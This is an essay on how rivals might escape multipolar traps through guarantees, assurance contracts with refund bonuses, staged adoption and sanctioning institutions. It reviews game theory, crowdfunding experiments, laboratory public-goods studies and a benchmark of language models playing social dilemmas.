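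The price is $299 a month for each of the thousand fish farms, or $299,000 in total. Together, the farms would earn $700,000 from a clean lake and nothing from a polluted one, so they could afford to fund the payments themselves. But the sponsor has no way to collect the money from them, and it must also consider what they will do when the payments stop.

A sponsor can get players to choose an outcome that is already an equilibrium without paying anything, because no player can gain by departing from it alone. Suppose a sponsor in the running stag hunt example promises 3.5 points to anyone who cooperates alone. Cooperating now earns a player 4 points if the other player cooperates and 3.5 if not, while defecting still earns 3. Both players therefore cooperate, and the sponsor owes nothing because neither cooperated alone.

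Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which two users choose between a fast machine and a slow one. The fast machine is worth 6 to a user who has it alone and the slow one is worth 4, and sharing a machine halves its value to each user. The sponsor promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast machine, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first user now does best with the fast machine and the second with the slow one. They choose different machines, as the sponsor wanted, so the sponsor again pays nothing.

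This is encouraging for anyone trying to escape a multipolar trap in stages. Once a mechanism has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a believable guarantee can move the players to cooperation at no cost. The expensive step is therefore the earlier one, removing the temptation to defect against a cooperator.

However, a guarantee depends on the sponsor's reputation and reserves. The sponsor must also be able to see what the players do. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that free implementation is impossible in general if players have private information about their own payoffs. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) uses the method to design payments for transport operators, and assumes that the operators trust the sponsor and avoid dominated choices.

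### An experiment with language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested four families of mechanism on language models, in what they describe as the first comparative study of its kind. Their *CoopEval* benchmark had six players, all based on models from 2024 or 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each player to maximise its own points and described the games without their familiar names.

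The models played four dilemmas. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the running example. In a public goods game, each of three players decided whether to put 1 point into a pot, which then grew by half and was shared equally among all three. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers chose prices from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gained at the other's expense, so each had a reason to undercut the other. In a trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who could multiply it and then either share the proceeds or keep them.

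Each game had a plain version and several versions with a mechanism:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains 1 point now and costs 1 point in every later round if the partner never forgives, and players can expect four more rounds.
- **Reputation:** players changed partners each round but could see a new partner's recent record. A fuller version also included the records of that partner's earlier partners.
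- **Mediation:** each player proposed a mediator, all of them voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner.
- **Contracts:** the players proposed and voted on payments in the same way, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone signed.

Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

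| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

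Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Contracts did best on average, but the reported margins of error for contracts and mediation overlap. The lead of contracts over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game, and the two hardly differ in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator even when doing so would have raised their payoffs, which made mediation less effective.

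The models cooperated mainly out of self-interest, judging by the reasons they gave. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2, which was also one of the players, classify these reasons, and the most common under each mechanism were maximising the player's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. This favours the proposal, because a mechanism that relied on goodwill would be of little use between determined rivals.

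The poor results for reputation are more surprising. More information about past partners made the results worse, and the models cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly, and note that a few defectors can make outcomes worse for everyone when partners keep changing. An earlier experiment they cite found the reverse pattern in people, who tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity.

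A mechanism can also produce a high average payoff while leaving one player worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged about 0.85 points, less than the 1.04 it got with no mechanism, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation. These figures are very uncertain (Claude's average has a margin of error of 0.62), but they fit the researchers' remark that Claude was sometimes too nice under contracts. A real competitor with results like Claude's would stop signing contracts, no matter how much they raised the total payoff.

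Tewolde and colleagues then applied replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of the six models and letting the better-scoring ones become more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 7% to 2% as the more cooperative models died out. It rose to 99% with repetition and to practically 100% with mediation or contracts. They did not run this test for reputation because partners kept changing, which left no fixed match-ups to compare. The competitive pressure that eliminates cooperators in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma therefore favoured them once a suitable mechanism was in place, as it must if competition is to lead out of a trap.

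But the experiment started with the mechanism already in place. Taking part was voluntary only in the sense that a model could refuse to sign or delegate. The researchers built the system, paid for it and asked every player to propose terms. The replicator dynamics then selected among models that all had access to the same mechanism, so no population with contracts had to compete against one without them. No model had to give up an advantage elsewhere to take part. Only these six models competed. Models trained specifically to exploit a mechanism might have done better against it, and Tewolde and colleagues leave that question to future work.

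Tewolde and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium under contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller version of reputation, provided that the repeated games are likely enough to continue. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four. With contracts, for example, a player can do no better than defect if everyone else will reject the contract and defect. The proof covers both contracts and the fuller version of reputation, yet the models achieved 80% of the possible gain with contracts and 23% with that version of reputation.

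## When joining pays and how the first members are won

All six language models in *CoopEval* had the mechanism from the first round. A mechanism offered to real rivals starts with no members, and much of its promised benefit may depend on having many. A firm deciding whether to join will compare what members earn with what outsiders earn. The mechanism's competitive advantage at x is how much more members earn than outsiders when a share x of firms has joined.

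This is a harder test to pass than whether members gain. The fish farmers gained from their pact, but Mike gained more by staying out. In the replicator model, the members of such a pact become rarer no matter how much they gain.

### Schelling's curves

Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a bad head injury from a stick in 1969, but other professionals went on playing without helmets. One told *Newsweek* that this was foolish but he did it "because the other guys don't". Yet according to the *Taipei Times* (2005), when hockey players vote in secret, they almost always favour a rule requiring everyone to wear a helmet.

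The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used the story to introduce a way to graph such choices. The horizontal axis shows how many of the others cooperate. One curve shows what a person earns by cooperating, and the other shows what they earn by defecting. The vertical gap between the curves is the competitive advantage. If the cooperators' curve starts below the defectors' curve and then rises above it, the crossing marks the adoption threshold, which is the share of actors that must have joined before the next one does better by joining.

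For the fish farms, the curves never cross. With m filters running on the lake, a farm without one earns m dollars a month and a farm with one earns m − 300, so joining never pays, however many members there are. A binding pact among 301 farms would still benefit its members, who would each earn $1 a month instead of nothing, while the 699 farms outside it would each earn $301.

Those outsiders could then form a pact of their own. A second group of 301 would gain by doing so, as would a third, bringing the number of filters to 903. The last 97 farms would not gain from a pact, because filters would cost each of them $300 and raise its earnings by only $97. Every farmer would like to be among those 97. Schelling points out that a first coalition can also be too large. If 750 farms sign the first pact, the remaining 250 are too few to gain from a second, and the lake ends up with 750 filters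 instead of 903.

The gap between the curves can also change as more people join. When some whalers limit their catch, there are more whales for those who don't, so the temptation to stay out may grow with each new member. When shipowners split the cost of a lighthouse, each new contributor lowers the share the next one would pay. Both groups face a prisoner's dilemma at first, but recruiting shipowners gets easier as more of them contribute.

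Schelling distinguishes improvements that sustain themselves once people expect them from those that need continuous enforcement. A mechanism whose curves cross can be self-sustaining. Its promoters have to get membership past the crossing once, whereas the fish farmers would need someone to enforce their pact every month.

### A model of adoption

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real market. Firms meet in pairs at random and play the running prisoner's dilemma. Members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, so a member gets 2 points from meeting a member and 1 from meeting an outsider. That averages 1 + x. Joining costs f, and the mechanism also gives each member a benefit s that needs no other members. A member therefore gets

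1 + x − f + s.

Outsiders get 1 from every meeting, but the members' cooperation can affect them in other ways. The outsider benefit, b, is the part of the members' cooperative gain that outsiders enjoy without joining. The outsider penalty, d, is the loss that the members' cooperation or rules impose on them. An outsider gets

1 + bx − dx.

The competitive advantage is the difference, (1 − b + d)x − (f − s). As long as b is below 1 + d, joining pays when

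x > (f − s)/(1 − b + d).

Suppose f is 0.3 and s is 0.1, so a firm that joins alone loses 0.2 points a round.

| | b | d | Joining pays once membership passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members keep their whole gain | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Outsiders enjoy half of it | 0.5 | 0 | 40% |
| Outsiders enjoy most of it | 0.8 | 0 | 100%, which is out of reach |
| Outsiders suffer a penalty | 0 | 0.5 | about 13% |

In all four cases, once membership passes 20%, members are better off than before the mechanism existed. But if outsiders enjoy half the gain, a member gets 1.1 points at 30% membership and an outsider gets 1.15, so members have reason to leave a pact that has helped them. With the penalty, a member gets 0.95 at 15% membership and an outsider gets 0.925, so firms want to join even though everyone is doing worse than before.

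A penalty can therefore spread a bad mechanism as well as a good one. Suppose each member gives up 1.3 points to join instead of 0.3, and the penalty is 1 point. Joining is the better choice once membership passes 60%, but when everyone has joined, they each get 0.8 points, less than the 1 point they started with. Competition favours mechanisms that give members an advantage over outsiders, so someone has to check separately that universal membership would be an improvement.

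The threshold falls if joining becomes less of a burden, if members get more from the mechanism on their own, if less of their gain leaks out, or if outsiders lose more. Reducing the burden, f, helps more when leakage is high. Cutting f by 0.1 lowers the threshold from 20% to 10% when nothing leaks, and from 40% to 20% when half the gain leaks. The burden can be social as well as financial. Schelling notes that vanity kept some hockey players from wearing helmets, although nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. A rule that applies to everyone removes the embarrassment of looking like the only player who is afraid.

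Choosing founders who already deal with each other also helps. Firms that do a quarter of their business among themselves would each get 1 + 0.25 − 0.2, or 1.05, from the day they joined, even if they were a tiny part of the market. The next recruit would also need to do more than a fifth of its business with members, so the mechanism would spread most easily to firms that already deal with them.

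Differences between firms can also help a mechanism spread. Suppose nothing leaks and net costs, f − s, are spread evenly from just below zero to 0.4, instead of being 0.2 for everyone. The few firms with net costs below zero join first. Once 1% of firms are members, joining pays for every firm with a net cost below 0.01, or about 2.5% of firms. Once those firms have joined, it pays for about 6%, then 16%, then 39%, and then everyone. The average net cost is still about 0.2, but membership now grows without anyone having to push it past a threshold.

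The threshold also disappears if s is larger than f, because joining then pays even for a firm that expects nobody else to follow. A fish farm would run its filter without any pact if the filter also recovered more than $299 of fertiliser a month. Making s larger than f is the most dependable way to start, but only if firms cannot get s without joining. If the filter came with a separate fertiliser machine, farms would keep the machine and switch off the filter. A benefit that outsiders can also have adds s to both payoffs, so it does not affect the decision to join.

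An easy start also doesn't guarantee that everyone joins. If outsiders gain more from each new member than members do, joining becomes less attractive as membership grows. If a lone joiner gains 0.2 and b is 1.5, the advantage of joining is 0.2 − 0.5x, so adoption stops at 40%. Schelling imagines health authorities telling parents that the best smallpox vaccination rate is two-thirds, and that once two-thirds of people are vaccinated, it is better not to be, which would still leave the parents to decide whose children to vaccinate.

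### Pledges that wait for others

When joining alone means a loss, a firm can pledge to join only if enough others pledge too. Suppose the mechanism has a 20% threshold and no leakage, and the pledges take effect once a quarter of firms have signed. If too few firms sign, those that did lose nothing. If enough sign, each signatory gets at least 1.05, compared with 1 for an outsider.

Organisers should set the trigger above the adoption threshold, rather than at the point where members start to gain. If half the gain leaks to outsiders and pledges take effect at 25%, signatories get 1.05 and outsiders 1.125. A firm that expects the pledge drive to succeed without it will not sign. With a trigger at 45%, signatories get 1.25 and outsiders 1.225, so signing is worthwhile, but organisers need nearly twice as many signatures.

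*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. Someone who works on the dike while the others stay home wastes effort worth 100. If everyone works, each person gains 900, but someone who stays home while the others work gains 950. People may stay home because they fear the others won't turn up, or because they expect the others to build the dike anyway.

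The mayor can address the fear of wasted work by promising to start only if enough people come to the town hall. People may still be tempted to let others build it. If he promises to start only when everyone has agreed, he removes that temptation too, as a unanimity clause would for the fish farmers. Agreeing is then worth 900 to each person if all the others agree.

But each person must still believe that the others will agree. Anyone who expects even one refusal has no reason to go to the town hall, and has a reason to stay home if the walk is any trouble. In a town of 25 people, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, and the dike gets built in only one of them.

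Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use the same kind of pledge, usually without requiring everybody to sign. Cason and Zubrickas (2019), in *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, report that about 36% of the projects launched on Kickstarter by October 2018 had reached their target. Of those that failed, 21% had raised nothing and another 63% had raised no more than a fifth of the target. People may have held back because they thought others would, or many of the projects may have been unappealing. These figures cannot separate the two explanations.

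### Paying people when a pledge fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which, if the project fails, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged. In *Better Crowdfunding* (Marginal Revolution, 2021), he describes it as a Kickstarter contract with refund bonuses. The following example is close to one in his *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017).

Ten people each value a project at 100, and it costs 600. An organiser asks each of them to pledge 70. If all ten agree, the organiser collects 700 and carries out the project. If anyone refuses, nobody pays, and the organiser gives 5 to each person who agreed.

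| Own choice | All nine others pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 30 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Pledging is better in both columns, so it is a dominant choice. Pessimism no longer causes failure, because someone who expects the project to fail should pledge to collect the bonus. All ten therefore pledge, and the organiser keeps 100 and pays no bonuses. Like the sponsor's guarantee in k-implementation, the offer works because people believe the organiser would pay.

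An organiser without competitors could charge each person nearly 100 and keep almost the whole benefit. Tabarrok expects rival organisers to bring the price down towards 60, which just covers the cost.

If the organiser requires all ten pledges, everyone again has a veto, and a rival who uses it costs the organiser 45 in bonuses. The organiser might therefore require only nine pledges, which would still bring in 630.

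| Own choice | All nine others pledge | Exactly eight others pledge | Fewer than eight others pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Refuse | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Pledging is no longer dominant, because someone who expects all nine others to pledge gets 100 by refusing and 30 by pledging. The project still goes ahead in ten equilibria, each with a different person staying out, but the ten people have no obvious way to choose among them.

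If they can't agree who will stay out, each may pledge with some probability. The bonus then still helps, but it no longer guarantees success. Without it, there is an equilibrium in which each pledges with a probability of about 79%, and the chance of getting at least nine pledges is about 36%. With the bonus of 5, these figures rise to about 83% and 46%. The bonus also removes the equilibrium in which nobody pledges.

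Tabarrok shows that if only those who pledge can use the result, pledging becomes dominant again, however many pledges the contract requires. For instance, a bridge could admit only its subscribers. Someone who refused to pledge would then get nothing, even if the other nine paid for the bridge. In the adoption model, this corresponds to reducing the outsider benefit to zero.

A larger problem is that organisers rarely know what a project is worth to each person. Suppose people's values are spread evenly between nothing and $100. Tabarrok finds that an organiser earns the most by requiring about half of the people to pledge, and that the contract then succeeds about half the time. The organiser's expected takings, after bonuses but before the cost of the project, equal the number of pledges required, multiplied by the project's value to the most reluctant pledger and by the probability of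 getting exactly the required number.

With 100 people, the expected profit is about 50 × $50 × 8%, or $200, although the project is worth about $5,000 to them in total. With 10,000 people, it is only about $2,000. Under Tabarrok's formula, the profit rises with the square root of the number of people, not in proportion to it as he wrote, because getting exactly the required number becomes less likely in a larger crowd. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on LessWrong, argues that these contracts therefore cannot raise much money unless the organiser can find many people who value the good above some known minimum.

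An organiser who knew that each of the 100 people valued the project at more than $40 could ask all of them for $40 and raise $4,000. The contract relies on such knowledge, so it is better suited to a dozen firms whose interests are well known than to a large anonymous public.

### What happened in the laboratory

*The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) adapts the idea to campaigns in which people choose how much to pledge, by making the bonus a percentage of each pledge. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first experiment on this design. Participants pledged simultaneously to one project at a time, with bonuses of 25%, 50% or 75%. Bonuses could make success more likely, but a very high bonus made it less likely, as the theory predicted. For example, if ten people value a project at 1,000 in total and it costs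 600, they gain 400 by funding it. With a 75% bonus, they would receive nearly 450 if their pledges fell just short, so they would gain more from the campaign failing.

Their 2019 experiment was closer to real crowdfunding because people could pledge at any time before a deadline, watch the total rise and choose among several projects. Bonuses increased the success rate from 30% to 60%.

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested the timing of bonuses on the same kind of platform. Groups of ten students at Purdue University had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student had a private value for the project, drawn at random between 20 and 100, and received it if the campaign succeeded, whether or not they had pledged. Two projects were always open at once. Some projects offered no bonus, some offered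 20% on any pledge, and some offered 20% only on pledges made in the first minute.

| | Campaigns that succeeded | Average raised by halfway | Average bonuses per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 43.5% | 164 | none |
| 20% on any pledge | 60.5% | 165 | 21.4 |
| 20% on early pledges only | 67.0% | 234 | 12.8 |

Both bonuses clearly helped. The difference in success between them could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost the organiser much less. When any pledge earned a bonus, people tended to wait. In nearly all those campaigns, the total got close enough for one person to gain by making up the rest. But this typically happened only ten seconds before the deadline, which left little time to settle who would do it. With the early bonus, the total usually got that close just before the end of the first minute.

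*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) concludes from a theoretical analysis that if the bonus doesn't depend on timing, everyone puts off contributing until the deadline and projects fail as a result. The students' behavior was less extreme, but their success rate still fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each round, whichever bonus they were offered, as they increasingly left their pledges to the last few seconds.

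In theory, nobody should have to pay the bonuses, but in practice they did cost money. Cason and colleagues calculate that if a project had really cost 273 and the organiser had kept the difference, the average return would have been 15.4 without bonuses, 3.1 with a bonus on any pledge and 16.4 with the early bonus. The early bonus therefore roughly paid for itself, as its one-point advantage over no bonuses is well within the margin of error.

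These experiments were also easier than real recruitment because every project was worth funding. The group's combined value was always at least 469, against a target of 300. An organiser trying to recruit rivals to an untested mechanism may be promising bonuses on something its members don't want. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, suggest that this risk can be useful. An organiser with a strong project is less likely to have to pay the bonus and so is more willing to offer one. The offer therefore gives investors a reason to trust the project. They report an experiment that supports this idea.

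Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a newer experiment by the same three economists, published in the *Journal of Urban Economics*. In it, a buyer needs several separately owned assets, such as neighbouring plots of land. Several owners must agree before any sale goes through, but an owner who holds out can earn more than those who sell. This resembles the case where nine pledges out of ten are enough. Offering owners a bonus if they agreed to sell but the sale failed increased the total number of sales by 35% in the second half of the sessions, and nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed.

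Rivals may be less cooperative than students. A commenter on *the economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, another LessWrong post, worries that some people would pledge to projects they don't care about in the hope of a bonus, and might try to sabotage a campaign that looked likely to succeed. A firm that profits from the existing rivalry would have even more reason to sabotage one.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In August 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* still based its case for refund bonuses on lab experiments. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) combined laboratory work with a pilot field experiment on ways to raise money from individuals to pay farmers for changing how they manage their land. But a pilot with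 donors is weak evidence of whether competitors would join a lasting arrangement.

### Unequal offers

An organiser can also pay the first members to join. In the adoption model, with a threshold of 20% and no leakage, a firm that joins alone loses 0.2 points a round. With a hundred firms, the organiser can offer the first slightly more than 0.20, the second slightly more than 0.19, and so on down to 0.01 for the twentieth. The twenty-first firm needs almost nothing, and the rest gain from joining even without payment.

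Each firm only has to believe that the firms ahead of it in the queue will accept, and it can, because their offers make joining worthwhile even if nobody joins after them. The payments total about 2.1 points a round, while a hundred members together gain 80. Giving every firm the same offer, large enough to persuade it however pessimistic it was, would raise the total to 20. The organiser can stop paying once membership is safely past 20%, because members are then better off staying than leaving.

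Economists call this approach divide and conquer. Ilya Segal analysed contracts of this kind in 2003, and in 2004 Eyal Winter showed that an organisation may have to reward identical workers unequally to make everyone's effort the only equilibrium. Unequal offers help because inexpensive equal ones would leave each firm waiting to see what the others do.

Paying one firm to join puts its competitors at a disadvantage, and they may object to the mechanism for that reason alone. The organiser must also convince firms that later offers will be worse. If the twentieth firm thinks refusing will get it a better offer next month, it will refuse, and so may the nineteenth.

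The 2021 crowdfunding experiment included a rough test of favouring early joiners, although the organiser paid them only if the campaign failed. In one version, everyone who pledged at least 30 qualified for a bonus of 6, and 63% of campaigns succeeded. In another, only the first five people to pledge that much qualified, and 48% succeeded, barely more than the 43.5% without any bonus. Limiting the offer didn't save money, because more campaigns failed, and the average bill was about 15 in both versions. When the bonus was limited to the first five people to pledge at least 50, 56% succeeded and the average bill fell to 9.5. Each version had only four groups of ten, so the differences are uncertain, but they suggest that a small early group is most useful when its members commit a lot.

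Fundraisers often solve the same problem by finding a large donor before they approach the public. List and Lucking-Reiley tested this by writing to 3,000 households on behalf of a university campaign (*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, 2002). Contributions rose nearly sixfold when the share of the goal that the letters described as already raised went from 10% to 67%. Promising refunds if the campaign fell short also raised contributions.

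Part of the increase may have come from donors who took the early money as a sign that the project was good. A founding group of well-known firms could similarly attract later members to a mechanism, both by bringing it closer to the threshold and by suggesting that competitors with a lot at stake had looked at the terms and found them worth accepting.

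## Whether cooperative institutions win when people can choose

The first members of an institution do not always have to be paid to join through bonuses or unequal offers. In some laboratory experiments, a minority joined a demanding institution without any inducement and at first earned less than the people who stayed out, but nearly everyone else later joined too. Communities with a mechanism also had to compete for members against communities without one in these experiments, unlike in the replicator runs with language models.

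### A choice between two communities

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2009), in *Voting with Feet*, divided 96 participants at the University of Erfurt into populations of twelve. At the start of each of 30 rounds, everyone chose between two communities. Each member then received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common project, which multiplied the tokens by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the community's members. In a community of twelve, a member who contributed one token got back only about 0.13 tokens from it.

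Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of one community kept and members of the other could spend on fining each other. Each token spent took three from the person fined. Without fines, members of either community earned 40 tokens each if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything. The participants were anonymous, but they could all see what both communities had contributed and earned.

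The two communities diverged sharply. If people cared only about money, both should have ended up with no contributions, because nobody would pay to fine anyone and so nobody would fear a fine.

| | With fines | Without fines |
|---|---|---|
| Members in round 1 | about 4 of 12 | about 8 of 12 |
| Average contribution in round 1 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| Average contribution in rounds 16–30 | 19.5 | 3.4 |
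| Average earnings in rounds 16–30 | 48.6 | 41.3 |
| Members in round 30 | about 11 of 12 | about 1 of 12 |

During the first fifteen rounds, members of communities with fines earned slightly less than outsiders, although the difference could be due to chance. In the last round, when contributions could no longer affect later rounds, 87 of the 88 people in these communities contributed all 20 tokens and the other contributed 19.

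In a large community, fines can deter free-riding at little cost to each member. If eleven of twelve members contribute fully, the one who keeps his 20 tokens gains about 17 compared with contributing them. The others can cancel that gain by spending 6 tokens in total, just over half a token each. They rarely have to spend these tokens if the threat is believable.

The same three researchers had published an earlier version of the experiment in *Science* in 2006. In that version, members could also pay to reward each other. Gürerk's thesis, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007), reports that about 37% of the 84 participants chose the community with sanctions in the first round, and 93% chose it in the last. Its members earned 38.1 tokens in the first round, against 44.4 outside, but from the fifth round on, people who contributed generously inside earned more than free-riders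 outside.

### What the founders contributed

The people who joined first in 2009 were more cooperative than the rest. Just over half of them contributed at least 15 tokens in the first round, compared with 15% of those who chose the other community. Fourteen of the sixteen founders who contributed that much also paid to fine members who had given less.

These founders probably came out ahead. A lead of 7.3 tokens a round over the last fifteen rounds comes to about 110 tokens, while in the 2006 experiment the members' initial deficit was 6.3 tokens a round and soon shrank. But a founder could have done better by waiting outside until others had established the norm. When newcomers who contributed generously moved in, their earnings rose from 40.1 to 49.1 tokens if they left the fining to others, but fell from 40.4 to 35.4 if they also paid for fines.

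Self-interest therefore explains why people joined the community better than it explains why anyone founded it. Sanctioning others did become less costly over time. In the last ten rounds of the 2006 experiment, contributors who paid for sanctions earned 98.7% as much as contributors who didn't, because by then there was little left to punish. Newcomers took up punishing more readily in the 2006 experiment, where 63% punished someone immediately, than in the 2009 experiment, where about two-thirds punished no one in their first round.

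Gürerk and his co-authors then asked whether the community succeeded because of who founded it or because it started small. They repeated the 2009 experiment with new participants and the same pattern of growth, but assigned people to communities at random. Average contributions in the community with fines were 11.0 tokens, compared with 18.7 in the 2009 experiment. In the first round, only one participant both contributed generously and fined someone who had given less. Average contributions also varied more between the assigned communities, with a standard deviation of about 6 tokens, compared with less than 1 when people chose their community.

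In a third version, six people stayed in each community throughout. Their contributions did not differ significantly from those in the assigned communities that grew, so slow growth seems to have mattered much less than self-selection. The evidence that choice raised earnings is weaker than the evidence that it raised contributions, because the later difference in earnings between chosen and assigned communities was only marginally significant.

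This complicates the advice to pay early joiners. Payment attracts people who want the payment, and they may be unwilling to enforce the rules when enforcement costs them something. Gürerk and colleagues did not test paid founders, but their results suggest that an organiser should look for founders who will uphold the rules, even if that fills the places more slowly.

The founders also had advantages that real competitors may lack. Nobody went bankrupt after a bad round, and moving between communities was free. Under replicator dynamics, a community whose members earned 38.1 while outsiders earned 44.4 would have shrunk from the first round and might have disappeared before its methods became profitable.

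Contributions also helped only people in the same community, so the outsider benefit in the adoption model was zero. A fish farm's filter, by contrast, cleans the lake for everyone. Gürerk and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl that is closer to the lake case. Outsiders there benefited from everyone's contributions but escaped the penalties that members faced. An organisation formed only if everyone willing to join agreed to it. By the final rounds, a large majority of groups had formed one, and about three-quarters of these organisations included everybody. But the groups were only a third as large as the populations in Erfurt, so each person could see that staying out might prevent the organisation from forming.

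Gürerk found that when he told new participants how the community with fines had performed in earlier experiments, more of them joined it at the start. They also reached full cooperation sooner and wasted less on punishment. Publishing the results of a pilot could therefore partly replace a bonus for joining a new institution.

In another of his experiments, members could reward but not fine each other. Contributions started fairly high and then declined. Cooperators mostly rewarded people who were already cooperating, which gave free-riders little reason to change.

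### Who pays for enforcement

Being able to change groups does little for cooperators if they cannot punish the free-riders who follow them. In an experiment by Ehrhart and Keser, which Gürerk and colleagues also describe, participants could move freely between groups, none of which allowed punishment. Free-riders followed the high contributors from group to group, and contributions declined.

Somebody therefore has to pay for punishing rule-breakers, and members can free-ride on that too. A community could collect a fee in advance instead of relying on volunteers, as taxpayers fund a police force. But members would then pay even when nobody breaks the rules.

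*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 238 students in Vienna. In each of 50 rounds, the students chose between a game without punishment, a game in which members could pay to punish others individually, and a game with a punishment fund. They could also sit out for a small, safe payment. In all three games, a member could give up 1 unit to provide 3 units, shared among the other members. If everyone cooperated, each member gained 2 units in the game with individual punishment but only 1.5 in the game with the fund, because each paid 0.5 to maintain the fund.

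In nine of the eighteen groups, the fund punished only members who failed to contribute to the common project. Members joined the game with this fund 1,149 times but paid its fee only 54 times, and no group settled on that game. In the other nine groups, the fund also punished anyone who had not paid its fee. Six of those groups settled on the game with the fund, and 88% of all decisions in the nine groups were to contribute to a common project, compared with 49% in the first nine.

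The fund won members even though they earned no more than people in the game with individual punishment. When the fund punished people who avoided the fee, its members averaged 4.46 units a round, compared with 4.49 under individual punishment. Its advantage was that anyone who stopped paying lost money at once. A mechanism that costs money to run should require its members to support its enforcement, because otherwise those who pay will be at a disadvantage to those who don't.

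The students learned mainly by copying strategies that were earning more at the time, which accounted for about 71% of their changes of strategy. But Zhang and colleagues gave them 25 practice rounds and did not let anyone punish cooperators, so the experiment shows what can happen when enforcers behave well.

### When people punish cooperators

In some places, people who can punish each other do not behave well. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports an experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities. Groups of four played ten rounds in which they could fine each other and ten in which they couldn't. Each token put into the common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, and a fine cost the target three times what it cost the punisher. The students could not choose their group or leave it.

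The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens in seven of the cities.

| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the sixteen cities, letting students fine each other made no significant difference to contributions, apparently because many students there fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had. When fines were possible, students contributed less in cities with more of this antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

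Revenge probably explains much of the fining of cooperators. Participants could not see who had fined them, but they could guess it was a high contributor, and those who had just been fined were more likely to fine cooperators in the next round. Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives, including resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad and a wish to come out ahead, which is an ordinary motive among rivals. Someone who cares only about the gap between two scores gains 2 points on the other player by spending 1 to take away 3, whatever that player has done.

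The students fined cooperators more heavily in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. This is only a correlation across sixteen groups of students, but it gives some reason to doubt that rivals can build their own enforcement where no authority exists. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal sanctions work best alongside trusted formal ones and are a poor substitute for them.

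The Erfurt experiments may have benefited from their location, since antisocial punishment was uncommon in nearby Bonn. But choice might protect a community even where such punishment is common, if people inclined to take revenge stay out until the founders have established a norm. Running the choice experiment in Athens or Muscat would help settle this.

A mechanism's designers can also restrict whom its members may punish. In an experiment by Ertan, Page and Putterman that Gürerk and colleagues describe, many groups voted to allow fines on low contributors but not on high contributors. Those groups cooperated more than groups with unrestricted punishment or no punishment. A contract similarly restricts punishment by specifying in advance what conduct incurs a penalty.

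### Voting for a different game

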